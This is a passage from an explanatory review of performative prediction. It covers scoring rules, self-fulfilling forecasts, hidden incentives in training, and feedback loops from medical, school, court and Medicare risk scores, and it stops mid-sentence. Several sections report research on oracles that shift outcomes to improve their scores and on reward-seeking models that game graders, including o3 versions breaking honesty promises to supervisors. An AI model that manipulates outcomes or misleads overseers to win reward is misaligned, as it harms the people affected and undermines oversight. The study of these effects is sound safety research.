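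Some results depend heavily on how people behave. Researchers often assume that everybody responds to a model perfectly rationally, changing their features whenever doing so leaves them better off. Under this assumption, retraining converges given natural conditions. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that if even a small fraction of people don't respond strategically, there may be no stable model. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) add that retraining can end at different stable models depending on where it starts, and can come to rely increasingly on data from the majority group.

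### How much evidence comes from real deployments

Very little of this research has used deployed models. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by releasing a series of real models and collecting the data that followed each one. Such a record would cover only the released models and would be of little use for studying a different type of model. Collecting it could also take years, and in fields such as lending it might be unethical.

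Most experiments instead take an existing dataset and add an invented rule for how people react, as the credit simulation did. Fybish and Susnjak likewise found that researchers had demonstrated many of the proposed algorithms only on theoretical models or synthetic data. These experiments can show that an algorithm works when people follow the rule, but not whether ε is below γ/β for a real lender, because the researchers chose ε.

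Real evidence is easier to get when a prediction can change the outcome but not the features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a study that tested whether predictions from a school dropout warning system used across Wisconsin changed what happened to students. If schools effectively helped the students the system flagged, being flagged should have made a student less likely to drop out.

Even then, data from a deployed system may not reveal its effect. If a model gives the same prediction to every student with the same record, nobody can directly observe how such a student would have done after a different prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe conditions under which researchers can separate the prediction's influence on the outcome from that of the student's record. One is that the developer adds some randomness to the predictions. Another is that the model sorts students into a few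 categories, so that those with very similar records sometimes receive different predictions. In either case, the developer must have saved each student's prediction.

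## What scoring for accuracy rewards a predictor for doing

A forecaster can improve its score by influencing people as well as by learning about them, so training an oracle for accuracy may favour answers that change the outcome. Whether this happens depends more on how the training program uses the score than on the choice of scoring rule.

### Why honest forecasts usually score best

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never expect to do better by announcing a number other than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other number does worse. In symbols, let *S*(*q*, *p*) be the average score for announcing *q* when the true probability is *p*, with higher scores being better. The rule is strictly proper if

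*S*(*p*, *p*) > *S*(*q*, *p*) whenever *q* ≠ *p*.

Squared error is an example, with the sign reversed because lower errors are better. If an event has probability *p*, the average squared error of announcing *q* is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is the penalty for being wrong about the probability, and it is zero if the forecast is honest. The second is the error that remains even for a perfect forecaster, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a 1% chance. A forecaster who can't affect *p* can't reduce the second term, and so can improve the score only by being honest.

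Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers commonly use it to train language models.

### A false forecast with a better score

If the forecast moves the outcome, *p* is no longer fixed. It becomes *f*(*q*), and the average squared error becomes

(*q* − *f*(*q*))² + *f*(*q*)(1 − *f*(*q*)).

The forecaster can now reduce both terms, which is why, for the shaky banks, the false forecast of 1.0 has a lower error than the self-consistent forecast of 0.6. The forecast of 0.6 has no penalty for being wrong, so its error of 0.24 is all in the second term. Announcing 1.0 adds a penalty of 0.04 for being wrong by 20 percentage points, but it lowers the second term to 0.16, for a total of 0.20.

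Greater knowledge doesn't solve this problem. An agency that knew exactly how depositors would react could calculate that 1.0 gets the best score, while a less capable one might never notice.

The best-scoring forecast can also understate the danger. If depositors react half as strongly, so that the chance of failure is 0.3 + 0.25*q*, the self-consistent forecast is 0.4 but the best-scoring one is 0.35. If the agency forecasts 0.35, the true chance is about 0.39. The agency scores slightly better with this lower forecast because it makes failures rarer, and rarer failures are easier to predict. This also helps the banks, although the score doesn't measure that benefit.

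Human life is fairly chaotic, so Rubi and Johannes worry that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everybody is dead or under the control of a hostile AI. The formula shows that a better score is no evidence against such an outcome, but not that any oracle could have the enormous influence needed to bring it about.

### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found that a scoring rule that solves the problem exists only for yes-or-no questions, and that even there it has serious drawbacks.

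The analysis starts from a general fact about proper scoring rules. For a yes-or-no question, let the curve *G* show the average score of an honest forecast at each probability. If the rule is strictly proper, *G* bends upwards like a bowl. A forecaster who announces *q* when the true probability is *p* gets an average score equal to the height at *p* of the straight line that touches *G* at *q*. *G* lies above that line everywhere except at *q*, so an honest forecast gets the highest average score as long as the forecast doesn't change *p*.

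When the outcome responds to the forecast, a small increase in *q* changes the average score at the rate

*G*″(*q*)(*f*(*q*) − *q*) + *G*′(*q*)*f*′(*q*).

Here *G*′ is the slope of the curve, *G*″ measures how sharply it bends, and *f*′ is the slope of the reaction function. The first part rewards moving the forecast toward the truth. The second is the gain or loss from moving the outcome. At a self-consistent forecast the first part is zero, so unless the forecast is exactly 0 or 1, it can be the best one only if the second part is zero too. The second part is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the curve is flat there, and for squared error the curve is flat only at 50%. For the banks, the two parts at 0.6 are 0 and 0.1, so the agency can still improve its score by announcing a higher number.

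Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, if a smooth reaction function is chosen at random, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is self-consistent is zero, again leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. They also proved that for any strictly proper rule and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function for which that probability is the only self-consistent forecast but another forecast scores better. Making sure that a question has only one self-consistent answer therefore doesn't ensure that this answer gets the best score.

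The formula also limits how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For squared error, the gap between the forecast and the true chance is at most the slope of the reaction function times the forecast's distance from 50%. If changing the forecast moves the true chance by at most a tenth as much, the gap can't exceed five percentage points. In the example with the calmer depositors, the limit is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, which equals the gap between the forecast of 0.35 and the true chance of 0.3875.

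In simulations of yes-or-no questions with straight-line reaction functions, the largest gaps reached this limit for slopes up to one half. With stronger influence, the gaps shrank because forecasts can't go beyond 0 or 1, and a public that reacts very strongly makes almost any forecast come true. The researchers also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 random reaction functions. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.10, roughly equivalent to shifting seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Because the audiences were invented, we can infer little from these figures about how far a real oracle would stray.

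For yes-or-no questions, a designer can make the gap as small as desired by choosing a rule for which *G*′ is always small compared with *G*″. For the exponential curve *G*(*q*) = *e*^(*Kq*), the ratio is 1/*K* everywhere. If the reaction function has a slope of at most 0.5, setting *K* to 50 keeps the gap below one percentage point, but the same small mistake then lowers the expected score about 70 billion times as much near 75% as near 25%. Training with this rule would give a model almost no incentive to get the lower probabilities right. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially as the guarantee gets tighter. With more than two outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap as small as desired for every reaction function of a given strength.

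The exponential rule also favours one outcome over another. In the paper's bank example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether there will be a run on a bank, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The exponential rule gives its best score near 90%, so a nearly honest forecaster would have a reason to cause the run. A mirror image of the rule would favour 10%. A designer who knew which outcome was better could choose the version that favours it, but that would give the oracle a goal for the world, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

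### When training gives credit for influence

A scoring rule affects a model only through training, and training rewards the model for influencing outcomes only under three conditions. People must read the answer, or a program must act on it, before the outcome is known. The outcome must then count toward the score that developers use in training. Finally, the training program must give the model credit for having changed the outcome.

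Training on questions that have already been resolved does not meet the first condition, regardless of how the training program works. If 60% of the banks failed last year, no forecast made today can change that figure, and an exaggerated forecast scores worse.

Retraining on new outcomes can meet the first two conditions and still fail the third. Most training programs use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in the parameters would affect the score. In the formula for the rate of change, the term with *f*′ represents the effect of the forecast on the outcome. A program that included this term would push the bank forecast to 100%, while one that leaves it out stops at 60%, where the forecast matches the failure rate. An instruction to treat a quantity as a constant in this calculation is called a stop-gradient.

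An agency that retrains on its records leaves this part out automatically, because the records don't show how depositors would have reacted to a different forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if such retraining could settle on any of several self-consistent forecasts, the one it reaches depends on the starting point rather than the score. Prediction markets also settle close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has only a small effect on the price, since no trader gains much by moving the outcome.

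Reinforcement learning can meet all three conditions. The program tries different answers and makes the ones that scored well more likely. It doesn't need a formula for how depositors react, because their reaction already affects the score. Suppose the agency announces 60% to some large groups of similar banks and 100% to others. The average errors are 0.24 and 0.20, so reinforcement learning shifts the forecasts toward 100%. Training the same program on last year's banks would not give 100% this advantage, because the program's forecasts can't change what already happened to those banks.

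| How the agency trains its model | Can the forecast change the outcomes used for training? | Does the model get credit for the change? | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| On last year's banks only | No | No | Last year's failure rate |
| Repeated retraining that treats new outcomes as fixed | Yes | No | 60% |
| Reinforcement learning on new outcomes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Releasing several versions and keeping the one with the lowest error | Yes | Yes | The highest forecast released |

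The last row needs no sophisticated algorithm. A manager with a spreadsheet could do it.

### Hidden incentives

Developers may not notice when they move from one row of the table to another. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with very simple learning problems. They call an incentive "hidden" if a behaviour would improve the score but the learner acts as though it would not. They were concerned that a change in the training method could reveal the incentive even if the score stayed the same.

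In the first test, a model repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best honest forecast for both was zero. But if the model's forecast for the second number was above 0.5, the first number became perfectly predictable in the next round. Forecasting above 0.5 raised the average squared error in the current round by at least 0.25 but lowered the error in the next. When trained with ordinary gradient descent, the model almost never learned to do this, and its forecasts stayed near zero.

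The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many models side by side. It regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, the models often learned to sacrifice accuracy on the second number to make the first one predictable. The selection between models caused this change, since each model was still learning by gradient descent to reduce its immediate error.

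The second test was a game in which a learner played against its own previous move. Cooperating lost the learner half a point immediately but gained it a full point in the next round. The researchers programmed the learners to count only the immediate reward, so they should never have cooperated. They rarely did without selection, but they often did with population-based training, because learners that happened to cooperate collected the benefits later and were then more likely to be copied.

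Surprisingly, this happened even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a model that cooperates now has probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current score includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. They tested this explanation without selection between models, using Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. The learner again counted only the immediate reward. In three of five runs it still kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, because cooperation tended to coincide with the good results of earlier cooperation. Designing a program to ignore future rewards is therefore not always enough to hide an incentive to influence the future.

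One remedy, called "context swapping", moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner received the benefits of its influence. This nearly eliminated the problem in both tests, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection happened after every round.

It did not work well in a third experiment, a simulated news site. A model predicted which type of article each visitor would click, and the site put that type at the top. Seeing an article increased visitors' interest in its topic, and visitors who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the model became accurate sooner, but the mix of visitors also changed faster, and their interests changed faster and more. The extra change appeared only among models more than 60% accurate. The experiment shows that selecting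 models for accuracy can increase their effect on readers, but it can't show how suggestible real readers are, because the researchers built the visitors' reactions into the simulation.

Krueger and colleagues don't think all such effects are bad. If a driver brakes because an alarm predicts a collision, the prediction turns out to be false, but the alarm has helped prevent a crash. A developer who scored the alarm only on whether the predicted collisions happened would penalise it for preventing them.

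### Is careful credit assignment enough?

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski wrote a short story about this problem, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. In the story, a start-up is building a machine to forecast everything from the weather to politics. An intern objects that the machine's forecasts will shape events once everyone consults it, and a debate follows about whether it will learn to exploit this.

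Some readers replied that a machine trained by something like gradient descent would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. More generally, developers choose which outcomes to train on. They can leave out any outcome that an answer might have influenced, as the counterfactual oracle does, or they can treat the outcomes as fixed. In the bank example this works perfectly, since the forecast settles at 60%. The objection refutes the claim that every predictor trained for accuracy will learn to manipulate people.

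Yet the precaution has to cover every process that selects between models, including decisions by people. Krueger and colleagues trained their learners in a suitably short-sighted way, but the outer round of selection undid the effect. A company could likewise undo the effect of a stop-gradient used in training by releasing whichever model has the best record with customers.

Careful credit assignment also doesn't determine what a model has learned. Suppose two models are trained entirely on resolved questions. One reports how likely an event is, and the other gives whichever answer it calculates will score best. Their answers to resolved questions are identical, so the training can't distinguish between them. When depositors start reading the forecasts, the first model might forecast 60% and the second 100%. Neither would have been rewarded for influencing outcomes, but a sufficiently capable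 model could infer that forecasts can be self-fulfilling.

Rubi and Johannes consider it plausible that many training methods produce a "myopic" oracle, which considers only the accuracy of its current forecast and ignores effects on later ones. They add that nobody can yet guarantee or check this. Myopia would have prevented the trick with the two random numbers, where the benefit came a round later. It would not stop a model from announcing 100% for the banks, because doing so improves that same forecast's score. To avoid that, the oracle would have to be consequence-blind. Rubi and Johannes think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training process that would make it more likely.

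A model might not need to recognise itself to make self-fulfilling prophecies. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a follow-up to the debate over Demski's story, considers a machine that has only a vague outside view of itself, as one predictor among others. Its belief that the world contains extremely accurate predictors could be enough. For example, it might reason that whatever such a predictor announces will probably happen, and then treat its own draft forecast as evidence of what will happen.

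### Evidence from current models

Researchers have started to test whether training produces models that work out what will score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. They call the automated process that scores a model's output the "grader", and they call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

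To measure this, they trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. For a late version of o3, the copy trained to think that the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it thought the grader rewarded.

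The researchers also tested coding style, such as whether a model used single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference as reinforcement learning went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the models' choices changed comparatively little. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, training it to cheat on its tasks raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

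These results matter for oracles because a reward-seeking forecaster, like the second of the two imagined models, would announce 100% for the banks if it expected a grader to score it on the outcome. But the tasks involved coding and honesty, and no model had to make a forecast that could change its own outcome. The effect may also be specific to certain models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

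Other researchers are studying why reinforcement learning makes some traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by researchers from four organisations, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures involved. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. One plausible reason is that working out what the grader rewards helps with every task, while a trick for one kind of task helps only with that kind.

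*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If *z* is a trait and *w* is the degree to which selection multiplies its carriers, the average trait changes by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*,

where a bar means an average. The covariance, Cov, is positive if carriers with more of the trait tend to multiply more. The last term covers changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next.

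The equation shows how exaggeration could spread among forecasters. Suppose three versions of the agency's model announce 50%, 60% and 70%. If the agency releases each to a separate group of banks, their average errors are 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23. Higher forecasts score better, so copying the best versions raises the average forecast. If the agency instead tests all three on old data in which 60% of the banks failed, the errors are 0.25, 0.24 and 0.25. The covariance is then zero, and selection doesn't tend to raise or lower the average.

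The researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. They tracked features of the model's internal activity that were not part of the reward over 20 training updates. They froze the layers that produced these features, which removed the last term of the equation. With those layers frozen, the equation accurately accounted for how the features changed. A habit of influencing outcomes could spread in the same way if it happened to accompany good scores, though the experiment did not involve such a habit.

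None of these studies observed a deployed model steering outcomes to improve its forecasts. This would also be hard to spot unless the developer had varied the forecasts at random, because a forecast that caused its own outcome would otherwise look the same as one that was accurate without affecting the outcome.

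## Risk scores that decide who gets treated or helped

Hospitals, schools and courts use risk scores to decide whom to treat, help or imprison. Those decisions change the outcomes that the scores predict.

### A harmful decision that makes the model look better

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The hospital decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients who would benefit more.

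To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose that radiotherapy doubles survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and does nothing for the others.

| Patients | Predicted survival | Survivors when everyone got radiotherapy | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Under the new rule, 20 more patients die within six months, yet the model now distinguishes survivors from non-survivors better. This ability is called discrimination, and researchers usually measure it by the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

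The model now overestimates survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, predicting 40% when the actual rate is 20%. If the hospital retrains it on the new data, it will predict 20%, which is correct as long as nobody treats these patients. The model is then performatively stable, and its average squared error has fallen from 0.24 to 0.20. The new data include no patient with a fast-growing tumour who had radiotherapy, so the hospital cannot learn from them that radiotherapy would help.

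Doctors do use predictions in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with poor prospects. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model gives a transplant patient with failing lungs a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After more such deaths, the retrained model gives similar patients a 0% chance.

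Some of these patients would have died even with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) counts their cases as self-fulfilling too, because the prediction changed how they died. After withdrawing treatment, doctors can't tell from the death alone whether the patient could have lived.

### A good warning that looks like a mistake

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the reverse case. A model predicts that a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is likely to go into shock within six hours. Doctors prevent the shock by giving fluids and hydrocortisone. The model therefore seems to overestimate risk more when treatment works better.

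Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of shock and another 100 a 10% risk, and that both figures are correct without early treatment. Doctors treat the first group, and only 15 of them go into shock instead of 40. The model has helped to prevent 25 cases, but its AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56, so a hospital that judged it by accuracy might switch it off.

Retraining could also undo the benefit. The new model would predict a 15% risk for patients like those in the first group. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, they would stop treating this group, and its risk would return to 40%. Fybish and Susnjak give hospital readmission as another example, since a high predicted risk can prompt extra care that keeps the patient from coming back.

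### What accuracy after deployment can show

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when accuracy is misleading in a simplified setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, *x*, such as having a fast-growing tumour. Before the hospital adopts the model, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if a group of patients does worse than before.

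The new rule changes the treatment of only one of the two groups. The AUC rises if that group's results move further from the other group's, and falls if they move closer. Whether a rise is good news depends on whom doctors treated before:

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | What a rise in AUC means |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with good prospects | Harm |
| No one | Only patients with good prospects | Benefit |
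| Everyone | Only patients at high risk | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients at high risk | Harm |

A fall in AUC means the opposite in each row. The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the sepsis example in the last. A hospital that knows its earlier policy can therefore learn something from a change in AUC, but only if the paper's assumptions hold, and in practice doctors rarely treated everyone or no one. The model's accuracy on historical data has no bearing on whether the new policy is better than the old one. In the paper's simulations, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC.

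The paper also has a result about calibration. Let *π*₀(*x*) be 1 if doctors used to treat group *x* and 0 if they didn't, and let *π*₁(*x*) be the same for the new rule. The group's chance of the outcome then changes by

(*π*₁(*x*) − *π*₀(*x*)) × (the effect of treatment on group *x*).

If a model was calibrated before deployment and still is, this change must be zero for both groups. For each group, either doctors treat patients as they did before, or the treatment makes no difference to their outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. This doesn't apply to the retrained radiotherapy model, which is calibrated on the new data but not on the old data, in which 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived.

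Losing calibration doesn't show whether a model did good or harm. In both examples, the model predicted 40% for the group whose treatment changed, and the actual rate was much lower. In the survival example, this meant that many more patients died than predicted, while in the shock example it meant that fewer patients went into shock, which was the aim.

### Retraining on the records of patients the model saved

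In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated how retraining affects models that help patients, using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. In the first simulation, a model predicted which patients would die. The researchers assumed that doctors acted on some of its correct warnings and saved those patients, so they changed the outcomes in those records from death to survival. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

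They required each version to catch 90% of deaths, so a worse model would raise more false alarms. After one retraining, the model's specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) was 9% to 39% lower than it would otherwise have been. An earlier version of the paper, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives details for the Boston data. When warnings saved only 5% of the patients the model correctly flagged, specificity after one retraining was 0.27 instead of 0.44, so the model raised a false alarm for 73% of survivors instead of 56%. Average specificity over all rounds of retraining fell less, from 0.60 to 0.48.

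One model can also spoil the data for another. Kidney injury sometimes leads to death, so a model that helps doctors prevent the injury also changes who dies. When the researchers simulated the use of a kidney model and then trained a new mortality model, the mortality model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower. In a third simulation, a hospital used both models at once, and acting on one model's prediction could make the other's out of date. This reduced each model's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

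These figures depend on the researchers' assumptions about how doctors respond. The simulations of retraining also assumed that doctors neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rates as low-risk, and that these patients have bad outcomes as a result. Some of the lost accuracy may not be real, because a warning that saves a patient looks like a false alarm in the records.

The researchers tried leaving out patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, or marking them in the model's data. Neither fully restored the model's accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. All these remedies require hospitals to record when staff act on a prediction.

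### Measuring a prediction's effect by experiment

Ordinary monitoring compares a prediction with what happened after people acted on it. It cannot measure the prediction's effect because it does not record what would have happened without the prediction.

The most direct solution is a randomised trial. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen hospitals or medical teams and comparing their patients' results with those of the rest. This measures whether patients did better with the model, regardless of how accurate its predictions appear.

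Such trials are expensive and can take years. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026), a review of trial designs, warns that a model may be out of date by the time its trial ends. The definition of sepsis changed in 2016, for example, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically under the new one.

A cheaper kind of test runs the model in a working hospital but hides its predictions from doctors. This measures the model's accuracy when its predictions can't influence care. *Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict 30-Day Re-Admissions*, the plan for one such study, acknowledges that the study can't show how the model will perform once doctors see its predictions.

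### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Researchers can sometimes study the effects of a risk score without a trial if an institution uses a cut-off. Since 2012, Wisconsin has predicted whether each public school student in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. Staff see a label of low, moderate or high risk, and the state recommends that they attend to high-risk students first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied the results for about 215,000 students.

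The system ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of students with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compared students just on either side of a cut-off. These students had almost identical predictions but different labels, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off would probably be due to the label.

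A high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised a student's chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. But the estimate used only the 1,888 students close enough to the cut-off, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6 points. For a moderate label instead of a low one, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The warnings may therefore have done nothing or a lot of good. A gain of five points is roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The method also provides little evidence about students far from the cut-offs, including those most likely to drop out.

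Monitoring accuracy would have given a very different impression, because students did much better than the system predicted. For instance, about 80% of White students with a predicted graduation chance of about 35% graduated. Successful help would also lead students to do better than predicted, as in the sepsis example, but an effect of around five percentage points could hardly explain a gap of 45.

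Randomised trials of similar systems have also been disappointing. After a year, a trial in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in the other outcomes it measured. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may lack the guidance and resources to help students effectively after a warning. They also question whether schools need predictions about individuals. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and using only facts about schools and districts is about as effective for identifying students to help as using individual predictions. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach would also be "much more actionable".

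*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The trial tested the advice and the data together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

### Separating the prediction from the record behind it

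Without a trial or a cut-off, it may be impossible to measure a prediction's effect, however many records there are. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, define the quantity that researchers need as

*M*(*x*, *ŷ*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, do(*Ŷ* = *ŷ*)].

This is the average outcome *Y* for people with record *x* if somebody set their prediction to *ŷ*. The "do" means that the prediction is set to *ŷ* regardless of what the model would have predicted.

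Suppose a model's prediction *ŷ* always equals *x*, a value in a person's record, and the average outcome is 0.8*x*. The outcome may depend only on the record, or the prediction may also affect it, with an average outcome of 0.5*x* + 0.3*ŷ*. Both explanations fit the data perfectly because *ŷ* and *x* are always equal. But if a new model predicted 0 for everybody, the average outcome would still be 0.8*x* under the first explanation and would fall to 0.5*x* under the second.

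Randomly varying the predictions would settle the question, and sorting people into a few categories can too. But randomising may be unacceptable in practice, since a lender, for example, would have to charge some borrowers randomly chosen interest rates.

A third possibility is that the model is more complicated than the record's own effect. If the prediction were *x*², for example, the second explanation would give 0.5*x* + 0.3*x*², which is a curve. Researchers could then detect the prediction's influence if they knew that the record's own effect was a straight line.

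The methods based on categories and complicated models also assume that the effects of the record and the prediction can be added together. Without that assumption, a cut-off reveals the prediction's effect only for people close to it, as in Wisconsin. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all three methods on census data with simulated reactions to the predictions. Including the old predictions in the data improved forecasts of what would happen under a new model when one of the conditions held, but made them worse when none did.

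### Scores that may cause crime

Courts use similar scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) argue that such a prediction can come true because of the sentence it leads to. In their fictional example, Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record, is arrested for a drug offence. A program rates him as high-risk, so the judge sentences him to five years in prison instead of probation. Another prisoner blackmails him, he joins a gang for protection, and after his release he kills a man for the gang. The program's prediction was correct, but he might never have killed anyone if he had received probation.

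The argument depends on two claims, one of which is that risk scores affect criminal sentences. When a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis, the judge cited his high score on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, among the reasons for refusing probation. The court later said it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that the court should have asked whether a different score would have changed the sentence.

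The other claim is that prison can make people more likely to reoffend, for example by cutting them off from work and family. The paper cites studies that found more reoffending among prisoners than among similar offenders who received other sentences. These comparisons are open to doubt because judges may have imprisoned people who already seemed more dangerous in ways the data don't record.

If both claims are true, testing a tool on past cases can make an irrelevant trait look useful. Suppose judges used to imprison people with blue hair more often, and prison led some of them to reoffend. Blue hair would then predict reoffending, although it had no other connection with crime. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen therefore want tools to give a separate prediction for each possible sentence. A judge might then see that Terrell's risk was high after prison but low after probation.

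Defenders of these tools can reply that judges without them also guess who is dangerous, and their guesses can come true in the same way. A low score may also keep somebody out of prison. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that risk tools have made judges more lenient in some cases, and say the important comparison is with what judges would decide on their own. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen accept much of this. They don't want to ban the tools, and they point out that a formula's effects are easier to investigate than those of a judge's private opinion. They show that a tool could cause crimes it appears to predict, but they don't identify a real case or estimate how often this happens.

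Predictions for each possible sentence would help only if they were reliable. Balcarcel and colleagues discuss the same idea in medicine, where a model would predict survival with and without a treatment. In the radiotherapy example, it would have predicted 40% survival with treatment and 20% without it for fast-growing tumours, which would have made the mistake obvious. But they warn that such models ideally need data from randomised trials, and otherwise rely on strong assumptions about why some patients got the treatment and others didn't.

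## How Medicare's readmission model becomes a hospital penalty

Risk scores in clinics and courts affect decisions about one person at a time, but Medicare ties payments to a score for a whole hospital. Since October 2012, under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP), it has paid less to hospitals whose patients come back too often after going home. The Affordable Care Act created the penalty, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates it. According to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, the program aims to make hospitals communicate better and involve patients in planning their discharge, so that fewer patients need to return.

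### Which hospital stays count

HRRP covers six conditions and procedures: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement. A stay for one of these is an index admission if the patient is at least 65 and leaves the hospital alive. CMS excludes patients who leave against medical advice and, for most of the conditions, those the hospital transfers elsewhere.

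The 30 days start at discharge. An unplanned admission in that time counts against the first hospital, even if the patient goes to a different hospital with a different illness. Planned returns, such as those for chemotherapy, don't count. A second return within the 30 days adds nothing, so the score depends on how many patients return at least once (Gupta 2020, *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*).

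HRRP also does not count observation stays as readmissions, because hospitals bill them as outpatient care even if the patient stays overnight. A patient who dies at home during the 30 days, without going back to the hospital, counts as not readmitted.

### From patients to a ratio

For each condition, CMS fits a hierarchical logistic regression, a model that estimates each patient's chance of readmission. In simplified form, it is

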